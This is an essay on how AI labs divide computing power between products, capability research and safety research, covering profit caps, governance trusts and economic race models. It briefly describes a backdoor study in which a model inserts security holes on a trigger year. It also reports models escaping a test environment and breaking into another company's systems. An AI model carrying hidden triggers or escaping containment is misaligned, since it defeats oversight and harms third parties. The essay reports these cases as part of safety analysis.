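# Will capped-profit AI labs spend their computing power on safety research, and how can anyone tell?

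## What labs use computing power for, and what the question asks

In March 2019, OpenAI moved most of its staff from a nonprofit into a new "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, 100 times in the first round, and any return beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. OpenAI (2019) said it needed to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission of safe and widely beneficial AI.

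OpenAI is the main example of a capped-profit lab, though it dropped the cap in 2025. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholder returns against a stated public purpose. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, a rival that has the same legal form but never had a cap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Both companies have since acquired enormous amounts of computing power, and their founding purposes do not determine how much of it goes to AI safety research.

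### Why frontier AI depends on compute

Compute is the computing power a lab uses. People measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or dollars. Labs use many kinds of chip, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed.

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program measures the error, and every number shifts slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of fragments. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems, writing code, and being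 helpful, honest and harmless among the things models learn in this later stage. A single stage of training can therefore make a model both more able and better behaved, which makes it harder to sort compute into "capability" and "safety".

Training with more compute and data has consistently produced better models, as the research institute Epoch AI notes in *AI scaling*. Labs have therefore bought more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

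Labs do most of their research spending before the run that produces a named model. They test ideas at several scales, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and they also generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI gives the tests at several scales as the reason that experiments take most of the labs' compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. "R&D compute" means all compute for research and model development, as opposed to serving customers. Capability research is therefore mostly many smaller jobs rather than one giant job that would stand out in a lab's records, and safety experiments run among them on the same kinds of chips.

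### Three uses for the same chips

A lab uses its computing power in three main ways. Capability research makes models more able, and includes training runs and the experiments behind them. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. Serving customers means running finished models to answer requests, which engineers call inference.

These uses compete because a lab has to commit to capacity before it knows how many customers it will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described Anthropic customers running into usage limits and outages as demand outgrew the company's servers, and cited a source familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours. It is less clear how freely labs move chips between uses. A reader commenting on the newsletter ChinaTalk disputed that research and customers continually compete for chips, saying that each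 research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it. That is thin evidence, but the two accounts are compatible if labs shift work from hour to hour within limits they set much earlier. In that case, the computing power available for safety research would depend mainly on how labs set those budgets.

Three categories do not cover everything. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes public reports on how labs divide their compute. It adds an entry for idle chips, such as spares and newly installed racks, and another for safeguard classifiers, the programs that check customers' use of a model for misuse. Running these classifiers is safety monitoring, which protects a system already in use. The compute it uses grows with the number of customers, whether or not anyone learns anything new about making models safe.

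### What safety research is

Much AI safety research uses computing power. Alignment research, the part most often in dispute, tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching or people cannot judge the result. Other safety research deals with misuse or measures what malicious users could do with a model.

In interpretability research, for instance, researchers run a model over millions of passages of text and record its internal activity. They then train a second network to break the recordings down into patterns people can recognize, such as one that appears when the model produces a statement it has the information to reject. Recording the activity and training the second network both take computing power, and larger models require more of it.

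In another line of work, researchers build a flawed model on purpose. For example, they might train a model to write sound computer code but insert a security hole when the prompt mentions a certain year. They then put the model through ordinary safety training and test whether it still inserts the hole. Each variation, such as a larger model, a different trigger or a different remedy, requires another training run.

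In a third kind of experiment, researchers study how people could supervise systems more capable than they are. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of answers, making some mistakes. Researchers then train a larger model on those labels to see whether it copies the mistakes or does better than the small model.

Safety projects can use little compute on small models or a lot on large ones, so there is no standard amount. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes figures that Anthropic released in September 2026. It reports the company's caveat that safety research generally needs less compute than frontier training, and that a share of compute therefore does not measure its whole safety effort. Anthropic has an interest in that reading of its own figures, but the reading is plausible. Examining a finished model often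 takes less compute than training one, and a team can spend months on theory or on reading transcripts while using almost no compute.

The line between safety and capability research is also blurred. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may both advance safety and improve the product. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect classification. Any figure for safety compute therefore depends on the rule used to classify the work.

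### Reason, promise, practice and proof

People who argue about labs and safety often treat four questions as one: whether a lab has a reason to spend compute on safety research, whether it has promised to, whether it does, and whether anyone outside the lab can check.

A lab may use computing power for safety research because it believes in its mission, fears an accident that would ruin it, or sells to customers who want a reliable product. OpenAI's 2019 structure was an attempt to strengthen the mission's influence by limiting what investors could gain. But a stronger reason, such as keeping up with a competitor's next release, can lead a lab to use that computing power elsewhere, so evidence about its motives or legal duties supports at most an expectation about what it will do.

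A promise is more definite when it includes a number. OpenAI's 2019 announcement committed the company to putting its mission ahead of investors' returns. It also described a staff of around 100 people working on capabilities, safety and policy, but set aside no portion of compute for any of these areas. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists a world in which the technical problems of AI safety are solved as the first of its five "pillars", a goal that a lab could pursue with a tenth of its chips or a hundredth. A board or a court would struggle to find a breach of either statement, whereas a lab can clearly break a pledge to give safety research a stated percentage of its compute by a stated date.

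How a lab uses its chips is a separate question from what it has promised and what outsiders can verify. A company could use a lot of computing power for safety research without having promised to, or it could keep a promise that no outsider can confirm.

Outsiders can estimate a lab's total compute because data centers use a lot of power and cost a lot of money. Epoch AI bases its estimates on disclosures of power capacity, financial filings, other analysts' estimates and its own study of data centers. Its range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is still wide, from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. But none of these methods can distinguish compute used for an interpretability experiment from compute used to test a new training method. Denain and Wu observe that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute.

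Anthropic nonetheless describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The two statements are compatible. Records show when chips ran and for whom, so compute is easier to audit than, say, the seriousness of a company's intentions, but only for someone with access to those records. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators that kind of access. Until a lab does so, the public has to rely on the lab's own statements.

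### Shares, amounts and denominators

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve customers, 46 for capability research and 4 for safety research. (The even split between customers and R&D roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025; the 4 is made up.) The safety share is safety research compute as a percentage of a stated total. In this example, it is 4 percent of all compute and 8 percent of R&D compute, which is the 50 units used for capability and safety research together.

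If the lab moves 20 units from capability research to customers and keeps safety research at 4 units, R&D compute falls to 30 units and the safety share of R&D compute rises to 13 percent. The safety share of all compute stays at 4 percent, but the lab can raise the share it reports without doing more research. If 4 of the units that serve customers run safeguard classifiers and the lab counts those as safety, it can report 8 percent of all compute.

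The 6 percent in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* is a share of R&D compute over one week. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to R&D. If that ratio still held in July 2026, which it may not have, the 6 percent would equal a little under 4 percent of all the company's compute.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the invented lab grew at that pace and kept the same percentages, its compute budget would change as follows.

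| Units of compute | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Capability research | 46 | 184 | 736 |
| Safety research | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| All compute | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Safety share of R&D compute | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Safety share of all compute | 4% | 4% | 4% |

After two years the safety researchers have 64 units, more than capability research had at the start, but the gap between the two has widened from 42 units to 672. If the lab instead cut safety research to 1 percent of all compute by the end of the second year, safety would still have 16 units, four times the original amount. The lab could then correctly say that safety compute had quadrupled, and a critic could correctly reply that its share had fallen by three quarters.

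The amount of computing power spent on safety matters more if a given problem takes a certain number of experiments to solve. In that case, fast-growing budgets help even if safety's share stays constant. The share matters more if every more capable model brings new problems, so that safety research has to keep pace with capability research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. Even at threefold rather than fourfold annual growth, a constant share would amount to nine times as much computing power after two years.

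One of the two percentages can also change over time while the other stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that R&D took a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024. If a lab's R&D compute fell from 65 percent of the total to 50 percent while safety research stayed at 8 percent of R&D, safety's share of all compute would fall from 5.2 percent to 4 percent, even if no one decided to give safety a lower priority within research.

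Finally, a share of dollars spent can differ from a share of calculations performed. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Safety research consists largely of experiments, so its share of a lab's spending may well be higher than its share of the calculations.

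## What a profit cap and a safety mission legally require

A company's legal structure determines who chooses its directors, whose interests those directors may consider and who receives the profits. Any of these could affect how much computing power goes to safety research, even if the company's founding documents never mention computing power. OpenAI has had three structures since 2015, and only the one it used from March 2019 to October 2025 included a profit cap.

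### The 2019 company

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which investors supply money and a general partner runs the business. The original nonprofit was the general partner, so the nonprofit's board kept control no matter how much investors put in.

The partnership's primary legal duty was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of the organization's principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake, and the paperwork had a prominent warning of this at the top. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

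OpenAI added that it would be willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors then received little or nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritize safety. This was a real financial cost to accept for safety, at least on paper. But the commitment concerned when to stop competing and didn't specify how much to spend on safety research in the meantime.

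Each investor and employee negotiated a cap in advance, and OpenAI expected later caps to be lower than the first round's. OpenAI also predicted that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed investors and employees. If that forecast had come true under the original terms, most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit.

### When a cap changes an investor's incentives

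Suppose an investor put $10 million into the first round. A cap of 100 times sets a ceiling of $1 billion. If *R* is the amount the same stake would return in an ordinary company, the investor receives whichever is smaller, *R* or the ceiling:

payout = min(*R*, 100 × $10 million)

| Return without a cap (*R*) | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
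| $300 million | $300 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Suppose the company could raise the return on this stake by 10 percent by moving chips from safety research to a new product. If the stake is on course to return $300 million, the move is worth $30 million to the investor, as it would be in an ordinary company. If the stake is on course to return $5 billion, the move is worth nothing to the investor, because the extra $500 million would go to the nonprofit. The cap removes the investor's financial reason to press for the move only once they have made 100 times their money. The Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise away part of any extreme profits, would also leave this incentive in place until profits became extreme.

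A cap can influence decisions before it is reached if investors think their returns might exceed it. An investor might have to choose between a steady plan that returns $200 million for certain and a risky plan that has a 5 percent chance of returning $6 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the risky plan is worth $300 million on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. With returns capped at $1 billion, the risky plan is worth only $50 million on average, so the same investor prefers the steady plan. If the risky plan instead offered an even chance of $600 million or nothing, the cap would not affect the choice, because neither plan could return more than $1 billion.

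Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law article, that weaker interest in long shots can work against safety, because investors with little to gain from a company's later growth have less reason to give up money now for its future, as stricter safety standards may require. Weaker interest in long shots might also help safety, so it is unclear whether a cap would raise or lower safety spending, even for investors who expect to reach their ceiling.

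In 2019, investors seemed unlikely to reach the hundredfold cap on returns. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan compared a return that large to investing early in a very good startup, though not in one of the most successful ever. Weiss notes that some critics thought the caps were too high to matter. They might have mattered eventually. An investor who bought in at a hypothetical valuation of $3 billion would see a hundredfold gain when the company reached $300 billion, or a higher valuation if new shares diluted the stake. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion.

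### How OpenAI loosened and then dropped the cap

Later investors negotiated their own multiples, and OpenAI did not publish a full list. According to Weiss, the press reported a rumor that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was capped at 20 times, or $20 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated in 2021 that the cap, originally 100 times, was by then in single digits, apparently for new investments.

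The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. A cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 200 times after four increases and 600 times after ten, by which point the cap on the $10 million stake would have risen from $1 billion to more than $6 billion. An investor below the cap would never reach it if their expected return grew by less than 20 percent a year.

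The day after the 2019 announcement, Irpan asked in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* how anyone could know that the cap on returns would not later rise from 100 times the investment to 1,000. There was little to prevent it. A higher cap would please investors and make it easier for the company to raise money, but the nonprofit would lose some of its claim to profits above the cap. Its board had to protect that claim while overseeing a company that needed capital.

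In late 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer have control. Weiss recounts a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. In April 2025, AI researchers, legal scholars and former insiders, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. In May, OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control, but still intended to replace capped stakes with ordinary stock.

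Altman said the cap had suited a world in which one company might dominate advanced AI, but no longer made sense with many strong competitors. This is hard to reconcile with investors' interest in removing the cap, since a cap that nobody expects to reach costs them nothing. Investors may also have disliked the complexity. Weiss describes how unusual structures create tax problems and legal difficulties for venture capital funds, regardless of the eventual return.

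OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalization, in October 2025. It announced that all shareholders now held the same kind of traditional stock, which gains value in proportion to the company's success. Weiss writes that this wording could mean either that the caps ended or that their nature changed. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which grew out of the April 2025 letter, states that the restructuring removed the cap. The group's reading is better, because a stake that grows in proportion to the company's value has no upper limit.

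Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued to undo the conversion. O'Brien reported that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found Musk had filed it too late. The outcome therefore did not settle whether the conversion broke OpenAI's founding commitments.

No frontier lab is now known to have a profit cap. Anthropic never had one, and Google and Meta develop their models inside ordinary listed companies. Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation and now belongs to SpaceX. Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. Weiss thinks this might point to a similar structure, but the company's statement gives no details.

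### What replaced the cap at OpenAI

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Virginia Business reported that Microsoft has a 27 percent stake. Under the capped structure, the nonprofit had a claim on everything above the profit caps. As a shareholder, it gains roughly 26 cents for every dollar the company's value rises, so the body responsible for the mission now has a direct financial interest in the company's growth. The nonprofit does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if OpenAI becomes as profitable as its founders imagined.

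The Foundation plans to grant $25 billion toward health and AI safety combined. The plan doesn't commit the company to use any of its own chips for safety research.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could set terms because of OpenAI's charitable status. Delaware law makes its attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) the day before the recapitalization closed. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same commitments.

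The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove directors. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or issue more Class N shares. The nonprofit's board can give up the shares. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change that would end its sole right to appoint directors.

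On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

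The California memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to devote a set budget or share of its compute to safety. If dividing chips between safety and capability research counts as a safety issue, the mission-only rule would stop directors from citing profit as a reason to give safety less. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Even if the term covers how chips are divided, directors could argue that capability research serves a mission of bringing the benefits of advanced AI to everyone. That mission doesn't imply any particular split between safety and capability research.

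A less prominent clause comes closer to requiring the company to provide resources. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models, research and technical tools it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle, that board could demand substantial support for safety research, although the clause does not mention computing power. It is unlikely to do so against the company's wishes, because the two boards have almost the same members. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that when the deal closed, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI agreed to have a second such director within a year but had not named one by September 2026.

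Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", citing a lack of evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged from the Musk trial, where Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its requests for information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also could not establish whether the committee had known of earlier containment failures before July 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

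If the committee can hold back a release, the company has a commercial reason to satisfy it, which can lead to more safety work. But the company might satisfy the committee with tighter access controls or more safety monitoring, neither of which requires new research.

### Anthropic's directors and its trust

Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' returns, the public purpose, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They may weigh profit in any decision, including one about safety. OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule on paper, but only for safety and security issues.

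The duty to balance is weak on its own. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the public benefit form legally allows directors to weigh the public interest against stockholder value, but does not make them directly accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe it as a group of experts with the power, over time, to elect a majority of the company's board. The three were Anthropic's outside counsel, so this is an insider's account.

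The Trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Its single share carries votes but no claim on profits, so the trustees don't have the financial interest in growth that OpenAI's Foundation now has. Weiss explains that they must still balance the same interests as Anthropic's directors, including stockholders' returns.

The Trust's majority depends on a director it cannot choose alone. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the Trust elects three of the company's seven directors and the other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. If the three Trust directors wanted to double the compute for safety research and the three stockholder directors refused, the seventh director,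 whom both sides had accepted, would decide.

Stockholders may also be able to change the Trust. The original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic called a failsafe. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic's registration statement later made more of the structure public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave.

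None of these arrangements requires Anthropic to spend a set amount on safety. The trustees choose directors but do not set budgets. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the company's decisions would have to go to the effort of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. For now, how much computing power safety research gets depends mostly on what the founders want.

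### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that it would become the most valuable public benefit corporation and spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience.

New stockholders will have little voting power. Just before the offering closes, Anthropic issues a special share to a company owned by its seven founders. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. Outside investors therefore can't vote the founders out to cut safety research. They can sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for the company and lower the value of employees' stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests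 that the duty to balance could lead some investors to value the stock less.

A listing also brings more disclosure. Gadinis expects much more information, partly because securities law requires it and partly because companies want investors' trust, and thinks this could be as powerful as the governance structure. That may be right for finances and major risks. Disclosure about research compute depends on investors asking how the company divides its chips and on the company choosing to answer.

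In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing but had not decided when to list. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over directors and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. The California memorandum requires advance notice if the nonprofit agrees to weaken its Class N shares, but does not forbid the nonprofit from agreeing.

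### What freedom to choose safety is worth

These structures reduce the legal risk for a board that wants to spend money on safety. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors received an offer from Musk in 2022 far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Gadinis argues that refusing it would have violated their duties to stockholders, even if they had believed Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. By the same reasoning, a lab's board could turn down a buyer who planned to close its safety teams.

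People who debated the 2019 partnership in online forums also recognized that freedom. One defender accepted that economic incentives were dangerous by default, but thought the safeguards were basically adequate and that the cap on returns mattered much less than the nonprofit's control over decisions. They also thought the partnership made OpenAI much less likely to become an ordinary for-profit company. That has proved partly right, since investors eventually got ordinary stock but the nonprofit kept its power to appoint directors.

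A public mission may also attract people who care about safety. Irpan described a mild feedback loop in which talented people who expect powerful AI soon join OpenAI, make it act more on that belief, and so attract others like them. Irpan thought the people who cared most about AI safety had gravitated to OpenAI and DeepMind. Such employees propose safety projects, argue for chips to run them, and can leave if they lose. Press reports attributed the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI to concerns about how it balanced safety and profit. But the loop Irpan described recruits people who want to build powerful AI as well as people who want to make it safe, and both groups need computing power.

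Irpan gave another reason to trust the company: "You can't make money if you're dead." A lab that expects its technology to be dangerous has a selfish reason to study the danger. This is some reason to expect safety research, but it applies equally to a lab without a profit cap or a safety mission.

### Permission is not obligation

Weiss doubts that these structures add much even to directors' freedom. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly present it as good for stockholders in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess such decisions, and venture investors rarely sue, because a reputation for suing would hurt them in Silicon Valley. The Twitter example is still good, but selling a whole company is unusual. For routine decisions, such as how many chips the alignment team gets next quarter, an ordinary board has almost as much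 freedom as a board under one of these structures.

Formal control can also fail when someone else controls what the company needs. Weiss points to money, computing power and knowledge as informal sources of power over a startup. Directors who put the mission first may still give in to investors or founders if they think the company would otherwise collapse. OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and did so, but he returned within days after staff and investors objected. This dependence strongly affects decisions about compute, because a lab that can't pay for its next data center won't have that computing power for safety research either.

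Weiss argues that profit caps fail to restrain many of the investors they are meant for. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to technology or to create demand for their own products. An investor that sells cloud computing to the lab can make money on every chip-hour, and a cap on its shares doesn't limit that income. It would profit from a larger training run even if its shares had already reached the cap.

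Safety-minded outsiders also may not choose well. Independent directors help mainly when managers neglect a danger for the sake of profit, and less when managers fail to recognize it, because directors usually know less about the technology than the founders do. A trustee who wanted to raise the share of computing power spent on safety would have to rely on the lab's own staff to judge whether more chips would produce more useful research.

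Weiss adds that unusual structures can drive away the investors and employees a startup needs, but accepts that this applies less to the leading labs. Anthropic adopted its Trust in connection with a $450 million funding round in 2023, when the median round at that stage was about $25 million. Weiss reasons from corporate law and startup finance, without data on safety budgets. The article therefore gives reasons to doubt that structure determines spending, but does not measure whether labs with special structures spend more on safety.

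Founders who wanted a firm obligation could try to give a chosen party a veto over any budget that let safety research fall below a stated percentage of R&D compute. Company charters and shareholder agreements can already grant vetoes over particular decisions, and could in principle include this one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have adopted such a term. OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute for safety research in a public announcement in 2023, but the promise never became part of the company's legal structure.

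## What economic models predict about safety spending

Company law leaves directors largely free to decide how much compute goes to safety research, so their incentives matter. Economists study those incentives with formal models of what a profit-seeking lab would do under stated assumptions. The models help identify which pressures favor safety and what would reverse them, but they can't establish how much a real lab spends, because their numbers depend on inputs that nobody has measured.

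### The basic race argument

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends an early model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each lab has a capability, *c*, which measures how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. Each lab chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the lab down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every lab with nothing.

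Another number, enmity, measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At 0, a lab doesn't mind losing. At 1, losing is as bad as disaster. If the labs know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = lead over the runner-up ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. At that level, the runner-up could draw even only by cutting its own safety to 0.2. Winning would be worth 0.2 to the runner-up, and so would letting the leader win, which is worth half of 0.4. If the leader took any more precautions, the runner-up would do better by cutting corners and winning.

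More competitors make the race more dangerous because the two strongest labs tend to be closer in capability. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the model's formula gives an average disaster risk of 23 percent for two labs and 45 percent for five.

In this model, a lab that skips precautions improves its own chance of winning but increases the danger to everyone. "Safety" includes any precaution that takes time, such as longer testing or a delayed release. A lab facing less competition could therefore take more precautions without giving safety research more computing power.

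### The same race in terms of compute

An economist at Texas A&M University, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model in which labs divide up their computing power. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Over that period, a capability index, *F*, rises from 0 to 1. Each lab's total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. The lab splits it into shares for customers (*i*), capability research (*x*) and safety research (*s*):

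*i* + *x* + *s* = 1

Capability rises at a pace that depends on the lab's existing models and on the compute it gives to capability research:

pace = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

The term *φ*(*F*) represents how much AI helps AI research, which Gan assumes grows tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times as much research compute to double its pace. A lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, because its growing stock of chips makes up for much of the reduction.

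Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × exp(−*S*)

The *h* term is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and the *k* term is the danger of training a stronger one. A year of safety research at 5 percent of compute cuts all later hazard by about 64 percent. If a lab slows its capability research, more safety knowledge accumulates before the most dangerous models arrive, but the lab spends more months exposed to the danger of each model along the way. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure increases it.

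In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. The absolute amount of compute has no effect, so 5 percent of a small fleet of chips produces as much safety knowledge per month as 5 percent of a large one. If the absolute amount also matters, growing fleets would help more than Gan assumes.

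In one economic model, three labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. A lab that slows down by a month loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money arrives later, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning fall. Slowing down reduces only the risk of catastrophe from that lab, which is a third of the industry's total.

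With these numbers, a racing lab slows down only if a month's delay by all three labs would cut cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083, which is three times 2.75 percent. Under a rule that binds every lab, no lab's odds of winning change and the labs together count the whole reduction in hazard, so a cut of 0.0025 is enough to justify the delay.

| Gan's scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
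|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |

Gan tries to separate the effect of the reward for arriving early from the effect of the shared hazard. Removing the reward closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research, removing the reward closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates will respond more strongly to any reward for speed.

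### What Gan assumed

Gan assumed the risk levels rather than estimating them. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the reward for arriving early at the level that makes racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the reward would have to be if labs raced this hard, but not that they do.

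If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8 percent, but the prize accounts for less of the gap, an average of 44 percent over the two orders of removal compared with 65 percent in the main scenario. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the shared hazard push labs in the model at least as far as a 50 percent research share, even without the prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates weren't for a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be more dangerous than AI development in general.

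The 0.06 percent research share under the common rule also calls for caution, because Gan leaves out what the public would gain from having better AI sooner. As a result, the labs lose little more than 3 percent interest a year by waiting. A rule that also counted those gains would probably allow faster research.

### What a required safety share achieves

Gan assumes that labs spend a fixed 5 percent on safety research, rather than letting them choose the share, and then tests what happens if every lab has to spend more.

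| Required safety share | Capability research when racing | Left for customers | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

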